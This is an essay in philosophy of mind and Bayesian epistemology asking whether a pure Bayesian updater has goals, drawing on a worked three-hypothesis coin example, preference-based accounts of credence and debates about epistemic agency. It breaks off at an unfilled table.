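# Whether a pure Bayesian updater has goals

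## The argument that a Bayesian updater has no goals

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strongly to believe things and how evidence should change the strength of belief. Its core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes. A pure Bayesian updater is about the simplest system one can build from those ideas. It holds a list of hypotheses with a number from 0 to 1 attached to each, changes the numbers by a fixed rule when an observation arrives, and does nothing else.

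A pure Bayesian updater learns, in the sense that with enough observations it usually ends up placing most of its confidence in the hypothesis that fits them best. A person who learns is normally trying to find something out, but it is less clear whether the updater is trying to do anything at all. The usual answer is that it is not. Formal definitions of "agent" and "goal" disagree, but informal ones are enough to state the argument. An agent is a system that selects among possible outputs because of what they would bring about, and a goal is the condition it selects them to bring about.

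### One coin and three hypotheses

A coin lands heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the updater does not know which. It starts with a credence, or degree of belief, of 1/3 in each hypothesis. The credences it has before taking an observation into account are its priors. The coin then lands heads. The probabilities of that result under the three hypotheses, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, are the likelihoods.

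Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.067, 0.167 and 0.267. These products add up to 0.5, which is P(E), the updater's credence in a head before the toss. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives the posteriors, 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which add up to 1. Replacing each old credence with the credence conditional on the new evidence is called conditionalisation. After a second head, the updater repeats the calculation with these posteriors as the new priors.

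| Hypothesis | Prior | After one head | After two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with probability 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.043 |
| Heads with probability 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.269 |
| Heads with probability 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.688 |
| *Credence that the next toss is heads* | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.694 |

The first head does not change the probability of the fair-coin hypothesis, because a head is as probable under it as under the three hypotheses on average. By the second toss that average has risen to 0.62, so a second head lowers the probability of the fair-coin hypothesis.

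The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditionalisation slightly differently, as striking out possibilities. Before the first toss there are six possibilities, one for each pairing of a hypothesis with a result. When the coin lands heads, the updater sets its credences in the three possibilities that contain tails to zero. It then multiplies its credences in the other three, which sum to 0.5, by the same factor (here 2) so that they sum to 1 and their ratios stay the same. The resulting credences are the same as under the earlier description.

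### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. When an observation arrives, a pure updater multiplies each credence by a likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. It does nothing else.
2. No step in this process compares outcomes by how good they are.
3. No step considers alternative outputs.
4. A system is trying to do something only if it selects among possible outputs because of what they would bring about.
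5. So nothing in a pure updater is trying to do anything.

Informal versions of the argument tend to leave out premise 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. This premise also depends on a definition more than the others do. Someone who counts any process that reliably ends in a certain state as "trying" will reject the premise, and so will have no reason to accept the conclusion.

Premise 2 needs a little care because the updater does hold numbers that can be compared, such as 0.533 and 0.133. These numbers measure how probable the hypotheses are. The multiplication would be the same even if the 0.8 hypothesis meant that the coin was crooked and its owner ruined.

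As for premise 3, a given set of priors and a given observation lead to one set of posteriors, and the updater computes no other. The rescaling step divides the credences by their sum, which yields a total of 1 whether or not anything checks for it. One might object that this step aims at a total of 1, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by the need to keep the credences a proper probability distribution, but that need is the theorist's reason for including the step.

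### What an agent has in addition

After one head, the updater records its credence in another as 0.2 × 0.133 + 0.5 × 0.333 + 0.8 × 0.533, or 0.62, and stops. Suppose a bettor who wants money has the same credences, and somebody offers her a 60-cent ticket that pays one dollar if the next toss is heads. The ticket is worth 62 cents to her on average, so she buys it. She would decline it at 65 cents.

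The bettor has a utility function and a rule of choice, both of which the updater lacks. The utility function ranks outcomes numerically by how much she wants them. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. This is the standard model of a Bayesian agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) attributes it to economics and game theory, and distinguishes beliefs, which concern what is true, from goals, which concern what is good. *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (2021) likewise treats the decision problem as solved only once the agent has both probabilities and utilities.

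In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) gives an example that shows how much a decision depends on utilities. A skater at Lake Carnegie believes four times as strongly that the ice will hold as that it will not. If an afternoon's skating is worth +1 and a dunking −1, weighting by these odds gives 4 − 1 = 3 for trying the ice, against 0 for staying off it, so the skater should go. If the dunking is five times as bad, the result is 4 − 5 = −1 and the skater should stay off the ice, even though the skater's beliefs about it are the same.

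The coin allows the same variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who loathes the anxiety of having placed a bet, and who therefore rightly refuses even a cheap bet on something she is very confident of. Give her a credence of 0.62 in heads and she turns down the 60-cent ticket. So the credences alone do not settle what to do, and a system that has only credences has nothing from which an action could follow. (Some theorists make the link to betting part of the definition of credence. On their view it is doubtful that a system without preferences has credences in the first place.)

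### Arithmetic and missing roles

People who find the argument obvious may be relying on either of two different ideas. The first, the argument from mechanism, is that the updater only does arithmetic, and arithmetic involves no goals.

The argument that an updater has no goals because it only does arithmetic proves too much, since a chess program also only does arithmetic. It works through the available moves and the replies to them, scores each resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the best one. Every step is an addition, a comparison or a write to memory, yet the program selects its moves because of what they lead to, which is what the informal definition of an agent requires. One can keep the argument and deny goals to the chess program as well. *Math for AI safety* mentions an "old reflex" of this kind, which assigns the goal wholly to the human operator. But then the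 updater lacks goals for the same reason as every other program, and conditionalisation is irrelevant.

The other argument, the argument from a missing role, is that no part of a pure updater functions as a preference or a choice. In the chess program, the scores function as a preference, and the search and final selection function as a choice. If those parts were removed, leaving only the routine that stores the position after each move, the program would still follow the game accurately but would not play. The pure updater seems to be like that routine, because its likelihoods and credences only track how things are.

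This is the better argument, partly because it could be shown to be wrong. It concerns a particular process, so finding a part of that process that functions as a preference, perhaps under another name, would refute it. It is also compatible with the view that machines can have goals, so it does not depend on settling that larger dispute first. Its weak point is that whether something functions as a preference is a matter of interpretation, and two people can look at the same multiplication and disagree about its function.

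### Where the view comes from

The view is common in informal writing. Participants in online forums on rationality often remark that Bayes' rule concerns only how estimates change with new data, so a system could combine it with any goal. A tobacco company's publicist could be as good a Bayesian as an epidemiologist. Some go further and hold that a general learning algorithm with no built-in utility function would have no desire to do anything. The first claim does not support the second. If updating is compatible with every goal, it does not supply the publicist's goal or the epidemiologist's, but it might still supply a goal of its own, such as accuracy, when nobody adds another.

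The distinction between a probability and its use appeared in print much earlier, though its early defenders were writing about scientists. In *Probability as a Guide in Life* (1947), which he had read to a meeting in 1945, Carnap held that a statement such as "the degree of confirmation of this hypothesis on this evidence is 0.73" is purely logical, so it has no factual content and no later observation can refute it. The statement doesn't include a wish to bet, but an observer who has that wish can use the statement, together with the evidence, to fix the longest odds worth giving, 73 to 27. In the same way, the coin's 0.62 supports odds of up to 62 to 38 for someone who wants to bet.

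A few years later, Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot do their work without judging what is good or bad. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses on evidence that is never complete, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also reported a reply from unnamed empiricists, who held that a scientist's task as a scientist is only to determine how probable a hypothesis is, and that accepting it is someone else's job.

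Jeffrey defended that reply at length. His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. The probability that the batch is free of live virus might be high enough to justify giving it to pet monkeys but too low to justify giving it to children. A scientist who simply "accepts" the hypothesis cannot serve both the veterinarian and the physician, but if the scientist reports the probability, each of them can combine it with their own utilities.

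Jeffrey stated the view fully, but he was not the first to hold it. Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk* that the philosopher Carl Hempel made a similar objection in a 1949 book review. Rudner's unnamed empiricists also came before Jeffrey, so the idea can't clearly be credited to any one author. None of these writers asked whether a system that only updates could have goals. Jeffrey's scientist is a person who has many goals but leaves them out of one task. Only the claim that the task can be done without them carries over to the updater.

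Rudner's answer to that claim was that determining that the probability is p is just accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. If he was right, every posterior involves a hidden choice. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his position. In a footnote about Carnap's system, he also conceded that choosing the function that assigns probabilities to hypotheses on given evidence may itself require a value judgement.

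Rudner's objection seems stronger against a scientist than against the updater. A scientist who works out 0.533 by hand has to decide when she has checked the sum enough times, and that decision should take into account how much depends on the result. The updater computes exactly by definition, so it has no such decision to make and stores 0.533 without applying any threshold for whether that number is right. The choice in Jeffrey's footnote is real, and it has a counterpart in the coin example, where somebody picked the three hypotheses and assigned 1/3 to each. That person may have had all sorts of goals, but the updater did not make the choice, which was complete before the first toss.

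More recently, *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* has treated pure inference as a decision problem in which the actions are statements, such as the different probability distributions an agent might report. With a suitable reward, the best action is to report what she really believes. If the updater's posterior were a report chosen from many options, premise 3 would be false. However, this framing assumes an agent who already cares what happens when she reports, and who has her beliefs before she decides whether to report them truthfully. The updater's 0.533 corresponds to the belief, and a pure updater does not take the further step of reporting it.

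### Confirmation as "a means with no end"

*Bayesian Confirmation: A Means with No End* (Brössel and Huber, 2015) criticizes the concept of confirmation, which some philosophers add to Bayesian updating. Its subtitle sounds like the thesis that updating itself has no goal, but that is not the paper's claim. In the sense that matters most, evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the probability of that hypothesis. The first head confirms the 0.8 hypothesis because it raises that hypothesis's probability from 0.333 to 0.533.

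Brössel and Huber ask what use the concept of confirmation has. It cannot serve its obvious purpose, which is to help determine how worthy of belief a hypothesis is. To establish that the head confirms the 0.8 hypothesis, one must already have the degrees of belief in that hypothesis before and after the toss, 0.333 and 0.533, and these are what the concept was supposed to help determine.

They then consider using confirmation to choose experiments. One can measure how much difference each possible result would make to a hypothesis, weight the results by their probabilities, and run the experiment with the highest expected value. This works only with a measure that gives old evidence no weight, because conditionalising again on an observation that is already certain changes nothing. Most confirmation theorists want old evidence to be able to confirm, so the concept of confirmation they want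 can't be used to pick experiments.

None of this counts against updating. Brössel and Huber say that the general Bayesian framework satisfactorily answers the question of what is worthy of belief without the added concept. The "end" in their subtitle is a use that inquirers might have for a concept. Something can be useful to people without having a goal, as a thermometer is. The paper therefore neither supports nor undermines the claim that an updater lacks goals.

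### Which process the argument is about

Premises 1 to 3 all concern steps, which so far have been those in the textbook description. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that credences change *as if* by the procedure it describes, and notes that other procedures can have the same effect. *Three or four ways to implement Bayesianism* (Pruss 2024) describes some of them. One system keeps a single set of credences and revises it after each observation. Another keeps its original priors unchanged, along with a growing log of observations, and calculates a posterior only when somebody asks for it. A hybrid keeps both the original priors and a set of current credences.

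After two heads, the rewritten book contains 0.043, 0.269 and 0.688. The system with the log contains 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and "heads, heads". Ask either one about the 0.8 hypothesis and the answer is 0.688. The difference comes out when somebody decides that the priors were a mistake and should have been 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With the log, it is enough to replace three numbers, and the next question gets the corrected answers of 0.082, 0.258 and 0.660. With the rewritten book one has to reconstruct the old priors first, and that can be impossible. Had there been a fourth hypothesis on which the coin has two tails, the first head would have sent it to zero, and no calculation from the current credences could recover what it had been. As Pruss points out, that lost figure may matter to the revision. (The revision itself is not conditionalisation, so whoever judges the priors to be mistaken is doing something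 that a pure updater does not do.)

Even simpler methods exist. A comment under *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, mentions a trained neural network whose coin-flip behaviour amounts to counting heads and tails. Two counters are enough for the three-hypothesis coin because the order of the tosses doesn't affect the posteriors.

Premise 1 is literally false of the system with the log, which only writes down a head when it arrives, without multiplying anything. The argument is easy to repair. The systems write down a head, add one to a counter or multiply on request, and none of these steps involves ranking outcomes or weighing alternatives, so the conclusion holds in each case. But establishing this requires inspecting the steps, because identical credences would not be enough.

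This matters because, as *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* observes, people typically define a Bayesian agent as anything that behaves in the right way, whatever goes on inside. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats decisions similarly: the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts a rational agent chooses, but not how the agent arrives at them. Such a definition suits someone who wants to know what a system will do, but the argument from a missing role is about how the system reaches its answer. A device could also arrive at 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 by generating thousands of candidate triples, scoring each one and keeping the best, and premise 3 would be false of that device.

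## A person who believes but wants nothing

The argument that an updater has no goals depends on the premise that something could have credences without having goals. Much of the theory of credence makes that premise hard to accept. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s all tied the strength of a belief to the believer's preferences, and in particular to the bets she would take. If having a credence consists in having such preferences, then a thing that wants nothing has no credences to update.

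### Reading a credence off a bet

The simplest version uses prices. According to a rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with a credence of *a* in a proposition finds it acceptable to pay up to $100 × *a* for a bet that pays $100 if the proposition is true. An observer can therefore infer a person's credence from the most they will pay. If Sally will pay at most $67 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.67.

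That works only if each extra dollar matters to Sally as much as the last one. A more careful version replaces dollars with utilities. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, sets it out for a bet that pays $1 if p is true and nothing otherwise. According to expected utility theory,

U(bet) = P(p) × U($1) + P(not-p) × U($0).

If P(p) and P(not-p) add up to 1, this rearranges to

P(p) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

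So Sally's credence in p is how far up the bet sits on her scale of value, which runs from getting nothing to getting the dollar. If it sits two-thirds of the way up, her credence is 2/3.

The method seems circular, because the formula requires utilities, and the obvious way to find out how much Sally values things is to watch her choose between gambles, which depends on her credences. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes how Ramsey avoided this problem. He starts with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself and thinks is as likely to be true as false. Suppose Sally prefers tea to coffee and does not care about bus numbers. She is indifferent between "tea if the next bus has an odd number, coffee if not" and the same gamble with the drinks swapped. Her credence in an odd number must then be 1/2. If she is also indifferent between that gamble and a guaranteed glass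 of juice, the juice lies exactly halfway between coffee and tea on her scale. Repeating this with other outcomes fills in the scale, which is needed before the formula can yield her credences in rain and everything else.

Now suppose Sally wants nothing. The dollar, the bet and getting nothing all have the same utility for her, so the formula gives 0/0. Ramsey's procedure fails even earlier, because she doesn't prefer any drink to another. If having a credence of 2/3 is just ranking a bet two-thirds of the way up one's utility scale, then she has no credences, and neither does a machine without preferences.

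This definition can't reveal a hidden goal in the updater. Inferring that the updater has preferences because it has credences would be circular, since on this definition nobody can establish that the 0.533 in its memory is a credence without first finding the preferences. The definition does cast doubt on the description of the updater as something that believes and learns. Without that description, the claim that the updater has no goals would be of little interest, as it would be for a payroll program.

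A popular defence of the rule that credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1 also relies on preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, somebody has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. She is willing to pay $75 for a $100 bet on the first and $30 for a $100 bet on the second. Exactly one bet will pay out, so she spends $105 to get $100. This gives her a reason to avoid such credences if she minds losing $5, but a person who wants nothing wouldn't mind. The betting defence alone therefore gives no grounds for criticizing such a person for having credences that add up to 1.05. There are other defences of the rule, including one that starts from judgements that one thing is more probable than another and doesn't involve bets.

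### The Zen monk

The best-known reply comes from Eriksson and Hajek's *What are degrees of belief?* (2007). They ask the reader to imagine a Zen monk looking across a valley. He believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2, but he is indifferent among all things, so offering him a bet on it would be pointless. They argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, preferences cannot be part of the concept of a credence. Dormandy (2012), in *Rationality*, follows them in treating credence as unanalysable, meaning that it cannot be defined in other terms.

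Elliott defends preference-based accounts of credence, but he does not think it helps them to deny that such a monk could exist. The obvious reason for denying it is that the monk would surely prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins, but Elliott sees no contradiction in the description of him. More importantly, the difficulty remains even if the monk is impossible. Suppose someone has preferences about only three things, and ranks a dollar above a dollar-if-it-rains, and that above nothing. Any credence in rain strictly between 0 and 1 fits this ranking. To derive a unique set of credences from preferences, theorists have had to assume that the person ranks an enormous range of options. Savage's theorem requires an available act for every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, however bizarre. Elliott notes that assumptions of this kind are widely regarded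 as the least plausible in any such theorem.

So he concedes that a person's present preferences do not always settle her credences, but he denies that the founders thought they did. Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, and treated beliefs as existing before the preferences they help to produce. His procedure for measuring beliefs begins with a condition that nobody without preferences can meet. Savage described his axioms as highly idealised and accepted that real people violate them and still have beliefs. On this reading, Ramsey's and Savage's methods of measuring belief give no result for the monk, but that does not show that the monk has no beliefs, just as the lack of a useful reading from bathroom scales in orbit does not show that an astronaut has no mass.

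In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced the psychological reading of his earlier article with the view that subjective probability is a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. De Finetti seems the most likely of the three to have held the strong definition, but Berkovitz reads his theory as treating expectation as primitive, and if so, it's not clear that he defined beliefs in terms of bets. The monk seems to be a good reason to give up the strong definition, whoever held it.

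### Whether the updater could come to care

Elliott's own account is harder to dismiss because it also counts the preferences that a believer *would* have. He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who want nothing and have different credences. Suppose Zee's credence that a certain mountain is Everest is 0.9 and Zed's is 0.6, but they behave identically. New evidence does not help to tell them apart, since someone who wants nothing will have no preferences no matter what he learns.

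Elliott suggests holding their beliefs fixed and varying their desires. Suppose Zee and Zed both came to want tea, with a utility of 1 for tea, 0.9 for juice and 0 for no drink. Each must choose between juice and a bet that pays tea if the mountain is Everest and no drink otherwise. The bet is worth 0.9 to Zee, so he is indifferent. It is worth only 0.6 to Zed, so he takes the juice. Elliott argues that some set of desires will separate any two different sets of credences in this way, at least if people decide roughly as expected utility theory describes. A complete record of what the monk would prefer under every possible set of desires would then fit only one set of credences. So the monk's credences can be what they are because of their connection with preference, even if he has no preferences at all.

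Elliott illustrates this with a robot called Robo, which has two compartments in its head, labelled "bel" and "des". Different combinations of settings can produce the same behaviour, so observers can't work out Robo's credences just by watching it. But if they could see inside, they could keep "bel" in one state, run "des" through all its settings and write down the resulting preferences. From that record they could work out which credences the "bel" state stands for, even if Robo's own "des" compartment was set to complete indifference.

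Unlike an indifferent Robo, a pure updater has no "des" compartment. An engineer could add a routine that assigns utilities to outcomes and picks the best bet, and the enlarged system would then pay up to 62 cents for the ticket on the coin. But the engineer could also connect that routine to a printed weather forecast that puts the chance of rain at 70%, and the result would bet on rain at up to 70 cents in the dollar. It would be odd to conclude that the sheet of paper had a credence of 0.7 in rain all along. So the test should concern what a system is disposed to do as it stands, with some link between belief and choice already in place. The monk has that link, assuming his brain is organised like other people's. A program has it if its credences feed a decision routine, even one with every utility set to zero, but a bare table of credences does not.

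On Elliott's fuller account too, a state that doesn't feed into preferences at all is not a partial belief. He allows that beliefs have many other roles, including some that the philosopher David Christensen used as an objection to preference-based definitions. Confidence that people will like her can make someone come off well at a party, and an athlete may perform badly because he expects to. Beliefs also respond to evidence. In Elliott's toy model, whose numbers are only illustrative, three roles have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a state counts as the belief in question only if the roles it fills add up to at least 4. He thinks that feeding into preferences is like the role with weight 3. A state that fills only the other two scores 3 and fails, however well it responds to evidence.

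He adds that an unusual or damaged individual can qualify because of what the same state does in typical, well-functioning members of its kind. This covers a damaged robot, but it doesn't obviously cover a pure updater, since a typical pure updater has no desires either.

One of Elliott's reasons for giving preferences so much weight is the case of a child who acts as if there is a werewolf in the closet, despite overwhelming evidence that there isn't. We say that the child believes in the werewolf, so we seem to trust the behaviour over the evidence. Elliott also thinks that only the connection with preferences satisfactorily explains why numbers between 0 and 1 are a suitable measure of belief. Both reasons are weaker for a machine. The updater has no behaviour that could conflict with its evidence, and its numbers are stored in memory, so nobody has to infer them. But we still need to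 explain what makes those numbers degrees of belief about a coin, since a bookkeeping program might also store three numbers that it rescales to add up to 1, as shares of a budget. The natural answer is that the updater's numbers depend on the tosses in the right way, though Elliott and his opponents disagree about whether that is enough.

Interpretivists hold that a thing has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation assigns to it. Elliott quotes a version from the philosopher Patrick Maher, on which the best interpretation is the one that makes most sense of a person's preferences. Every set of credences does this equally well for Zee and Zed, so an interpretivist could say that there is no fact about which credences they have. David Lewis's version adds a principle of charity, which favours interpretations that make the subject's beliefs reasonable given the evidence it has had.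 Elliott points out that this principle cannot distinguish Zee from Zed if they have had the same evidence.

Charity works rather better for the updater. If 0.533 is its credence that the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, its whole history is reasonable. Reading the same number as its credence in the 0.2 hypothesis would mean that it grows more confident of a bias towards tails each time it observes a head. This comparison doesn't require desires. However, Lewis used charity to choose among interpretations that fit the subject's preferences equally well. The updater makes no choices, so every interpretation fits and charity is the only constraint. That seems enough to say which credences the updater has if it has any, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that it has some.

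Someone who thinks credences require a link to desire should therefore describe a bare updater as holding numbers that obey the rules for credences. The argument about the updater's goals needs no other change, because its premises are about what happens to the numbers. Elliott's account does allow a believer with no goals, provided the believer is built so that it could have had some.

### A juror who cannot choose what to believe

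Even if the monk wants nothing, changing his mind might be an act. When the sun comes out and he sees the mountain's outline clearly, his credence that it is Everest falls. It is easier to judge whether such a change is an act in someone who also has ordinary wants.

A juror has a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecution plays a recording that is 500 times as probable if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Her odds of guilt go from 3:7 to 1500:7, which is a credence of about 0.995. She may like the defendant and wish he were innocent. She can still vote to acquit him, since voting is an action, but her belief about his guilt does not seem to be up to her.

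Many philosophers conclude that belief revision is passive. Kearl (2023) discusses several of them in *Epistemic control without voluntarism* and disagrees with them. Bernard Williams argued that if I could knowingly acquire a "belief" at will, whether or not it was true, I could hardly regard it as a belief, since beliefs purport to represent reality. William Alston thought that believing at will was psychologically impossible. Galen Strawson accepted that we act to prepare for thinking, for instance by setting our minds to a problem or dragging our attention back to it, but held that the thinking itself just happens. On this view, the juror can ask to see the recording again or put her fingers in her ears, but the resulting change in her credence is not her action. Hilary Kornblith called epistemic agency, the supposed agency we exercise in believing, "nothing more than a bit of mythology".

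Doxastic voluntarists hold that we sometimes have direct voluntary control over our beliefs. One of them, Carl Ginet, also uses the example of a juror. He thinks a juror who has heard strong arguments from both sides may decide to believe the witness whose testimony would clear the defendant. Matthias Steup claims more broadly that when we deliberate about what to believe, we end by deciding. He argues that this decision is under our control because we would have believed something else if reflection had led us to decide differently.

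Ginet's case is less persuasive about credences than about all-or-nothing belief. If the evidence is evenly balanced, his juror's credence should be near 0.5, and it isn't obvious that she has any more choice about that than the first juror had about 0.995. But she can choose whether to treat the witness's story as true when she votes. That is much like accepting a hypothesis, a step Jeffrey wanted scientists to leave out.

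Bas van Fraassen's voluntarism is aimed at Bayesianism. He thinks of holding an opinion as something like making a commitment. Dormandy reports that he endorses conditionalisation but denies that responding rationally to evidence requires it. He objects that Bayesianism has no room for large changes of view, such as religious and scientific conversions, and stops people from exercising their full epistemic agency. Critics of Bayesianism say that it reduces a rational person to a robotic data cruncher, which takes in evidence as numbers and gives out credences wholly determined by that input and its old credences.

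Dormandy accepts that the complaint is fair against one restrictive form of Bayesianism. She argues that the rules of probability don't specify what evidence is or what it takes to understand a hypothesis. A person's experience may supply very surprising evidence, and conditionalising on it can amount to a conversion. She also argues that updating is not voluntary in the strong sense. Her reply defends Bayesian people, whom she describes as sentient agents able to understand and engage with the objects of their credences. It does not extend to the pure updater, which is very nearly the data cruncher she wants to distinguish them from.

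### Agency without choosing

Another group of philosophers agrees that the juror cannot choose her belief but denies that this makes her passive. Gertler calls them agentialists in *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate* and concentrates on Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle. Moran points out that when deliberation goes well, a person doesn't have to do anything further to believe its conclusion. If the juror concluded that the defendant was guilty and then needed a technique to make herself believe it, her reasoning would have failed. Boyle appeals to the way we hold people accountable. Someone with munitions in his basement is accountable for not having removed them. The juror is accountable more directly, for what she takes to be true now, given the reasons she has.

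Pamela Hieronymi gives a related account in terms of answerability. In believing that the defendant is guilty, the juror has settled the question of whether he is, so she is answerable for the belief even though she did not choose it. Anybody can ask for her reasons, and "it just came over me" would be a poor answer, though it would be a good one if she were asked about a headache.

Gertler objects to the agentialists with the case of Diane, who is convinced by philosophical arguments that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Diane still keys an oil executive's car and thinks he had it coming. She notices the conflict, takes up mindfulness meditation, and in time stops blaming people. On Moran and Boyle's view, she merely controls her attitude from outside and is not fully the author of the result. Gertler argues that she is responsible for the result and that it is truly hers. This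 seems right about Diane, but it extends epistemic agency to something close to ordinary action, with a method and an intended result. A pure updater does nothing like meditating and would never need to, because its credences always change as its evidence requires.

Kearl offers a much less demanding account. In ordinary action, a person's intentions start her behaviour and keep it going. Sceptics about epistemic agency observe that intentions do not control beliefs, and infer that people have no control over their beliefs at all. Kearl thinks this inference fails because conditional beliefs guide thinking in the way that intentions guide action. A belief of the form "q if p" is a kind of plan for thinking, which records that the person takes p to be evidence for q.

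His example is Tia, who draws 99 balls from an urn of 100 and finds that all of them are black. She believes that the last ball is black if the first 99 were, and so becomes confident that it is black. Ham draws the same 99 balls, and then a hammer hits him on the head at just the angle needed to make him confident of the same thing. Tia's conditional belief caused her confidence in the normal way, and a different one would have led her to a different opinion. Kearl calls this belief-level control, which Ham lacks because his confidence merely happened to him. Belief-level control doesn't require Tia to will anything, reason consciously or care what colour the ball is. The juror would have it too, since her views about what such a recording would indicate took her to 0.995.

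### How a table of credences fares

A table of credences cannot have anything like the control over belief that Steup and Ginet describe, because their accounts require a decision and conditionalisation does not include one. It also cannot have commitments in van Fraassen's sense, because it cannot honour or break them.

The case is closer on the agentialist accounts. The updater's credences respond to evidence directly, and more dependably than any juror's. But for Moran and Boyle, the reasons that matter are the thinker's reasons as she sees them, and she herself must answer for the belief. The updater's prior and the likelihoods explain why its credence is 0.533, but the updater does not endorse that explanation. If the prior were silly, we would criticize whoever picked it.

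Kearl's account fits best, and in one respect it fits the updater better than it fits Tia. Before the first toss, the updater's credence in the 0.8 hypothesis conditional on a head is already 0.533, and the updater adopts that number when the head arrives. Had the conditional credence been 0.4, the posterior would have been 0.4. An electrical fault that happened to write 0.533 in the right place would be the counterpart to Ham.

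Kearl also wants conditional beliefs themselves to respond to evidence. After one head, the updater's credence in the 0.8 hypothesis conditional on the next toss landing heads rises from 0.533 to 0.688, which looks like such a response. But its credence conditional on *two* heads was 0.688 from the start. The prior already fixed how the updater would respond to every sequence of tosses, and the tosses only determined which response applied. Whether the updater meets Kearl's condition also depends on how it works. A version that merely counts heads and tails stores no conditional credences, so none could cause its answers, and it would fail Kearl's test while giving the same posteriors.

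The comparison with Tia and Ham supports only a limited conclusion. A pocket calculator shows 56 when someone enters 7 × 8, and a short circuit could also make it show 56. Calculators can thus work or malfunction without being epistemic agents. Tia's case involves more because her states are beliefs. Whether the updater has epistemic agency in Kearl's sense therefore depends on whether its numbers are credences, the question the monk raised. By Elliott's standard, the numbers in a bare table are not. A system with an idle decision routine and all its utilities at zero might pass both Elliott's test and Kearl's, and would then be an epistemic agent that wanted nothing.

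It would still not be trying to do anything in the original argument's sense, which requires selecting outputs because of what they would bring about. Tia's conditional belief leads her to infer from 99 black balls that the last one is also black, regardless of the consequences of her believing it.

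## A coin-counting machine put to formal tests of agency

A mechanical counter has two wheels, one that turns when the coin lands heads and one that turns when it lands tails. The two readings are enough to calculate the posteriors for the three-hypothesis coin, but the counter contains neither the posteriors nor the hypotheses. Calling it a Bayesian updater is therefore an interpretation, and the same may be true of calling anything an agent. Several researchers have tried to define exactly when such interpretations are allowed.

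### The intentional stance

Most of this work starts from the ideas of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone predicting a chess program can take what Dennett called the physical stance and trace its electronics, or take the design stance and rely on what its designer built it to do. Someone taking the intentional stance ignores both and treats the program as a rational agent that wants to win and believes its queen is under attack. Dennett thought we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

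The coin counter is a poor candidate for agency by Dennett's standard. If we assume that it wants an accurate tally and believes whatever its wheels read, we can predict that the next head will turn the heads wheel by one, but we could predict the same by looking at the ratchet. Still, how much a stance helps depends on who is predicting and what they already know, so the standard does not give a definite answer for every machine.

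### Reading credences off the wheels

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask instead whether an interpretation is consistent with how the machine works. An interpretation in their sense has two parts. The model gives the probability φ(s | h) of each input s under each hypothesis h. The interpretation map gives, for each physical state y of the machine, a credence ψ(h | y) in each hypothesis. Suppose the input s can take the machine from state y to state y′. The map is consistent if, in every such case,

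ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = ψ(s | y) × ψ(h | y′),

where ψ(s | y) is the credence in s before it arrives, obtained by adding up the left-hand side over all the hypotheses. Dividing both sides by ψ(s | y) gives Bayes' rule, with the credences for the new state as the posteriors. In other words, we can let the machine run and then read credences off its new state, or we can read them off the old state and then conditionalise. The equation requires both routes to give the same answer.

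Virgo and colleagues do not use the three-hypothesis coin, but it is easy to check. Let the state (i, j) stand for i heads and j tails, and let

ψ(h | i, j) = hⁱ(1 − h)ʲ / Z(i, j),

where h is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and Z(i, j) is the sum of the three numerators. At (0, 0) this gives the priors, and at (1, 0) it gives the posteriors after one head. For the 0.8 hypothesis, the left-hand side is 0.333 × 0.8 and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.533, and both come to 0.267.

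The same holds in every other state. After a head, the left-hand side is hⁱ⁺¹(1 − h)ʲ / Z(i, j). The right-hand side is the credence in heads, Z(i + 1, j) / Z(i, j), times the new credence in h. Z(i + 1, j) cancels, leaving the same expression. The calculation for tails is similar.

But other maps pass too. In Virgo and colleagues' example of a counter, every bias from 0 to 1 is possible. They also describe a simpler machine that stores only k, the number of heads minus the number of tails. They interpret it as deciding between a coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time and one that does so a quarter of the time, with credence 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ) in the first coin. (This formula corrects slips in the printed version.) The two wheels determine k, so the two-wheel counter has that interpretation too.

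| Biases the counter supposedly considers | Credence in heads after one head | After two heads |
|---|---|---|
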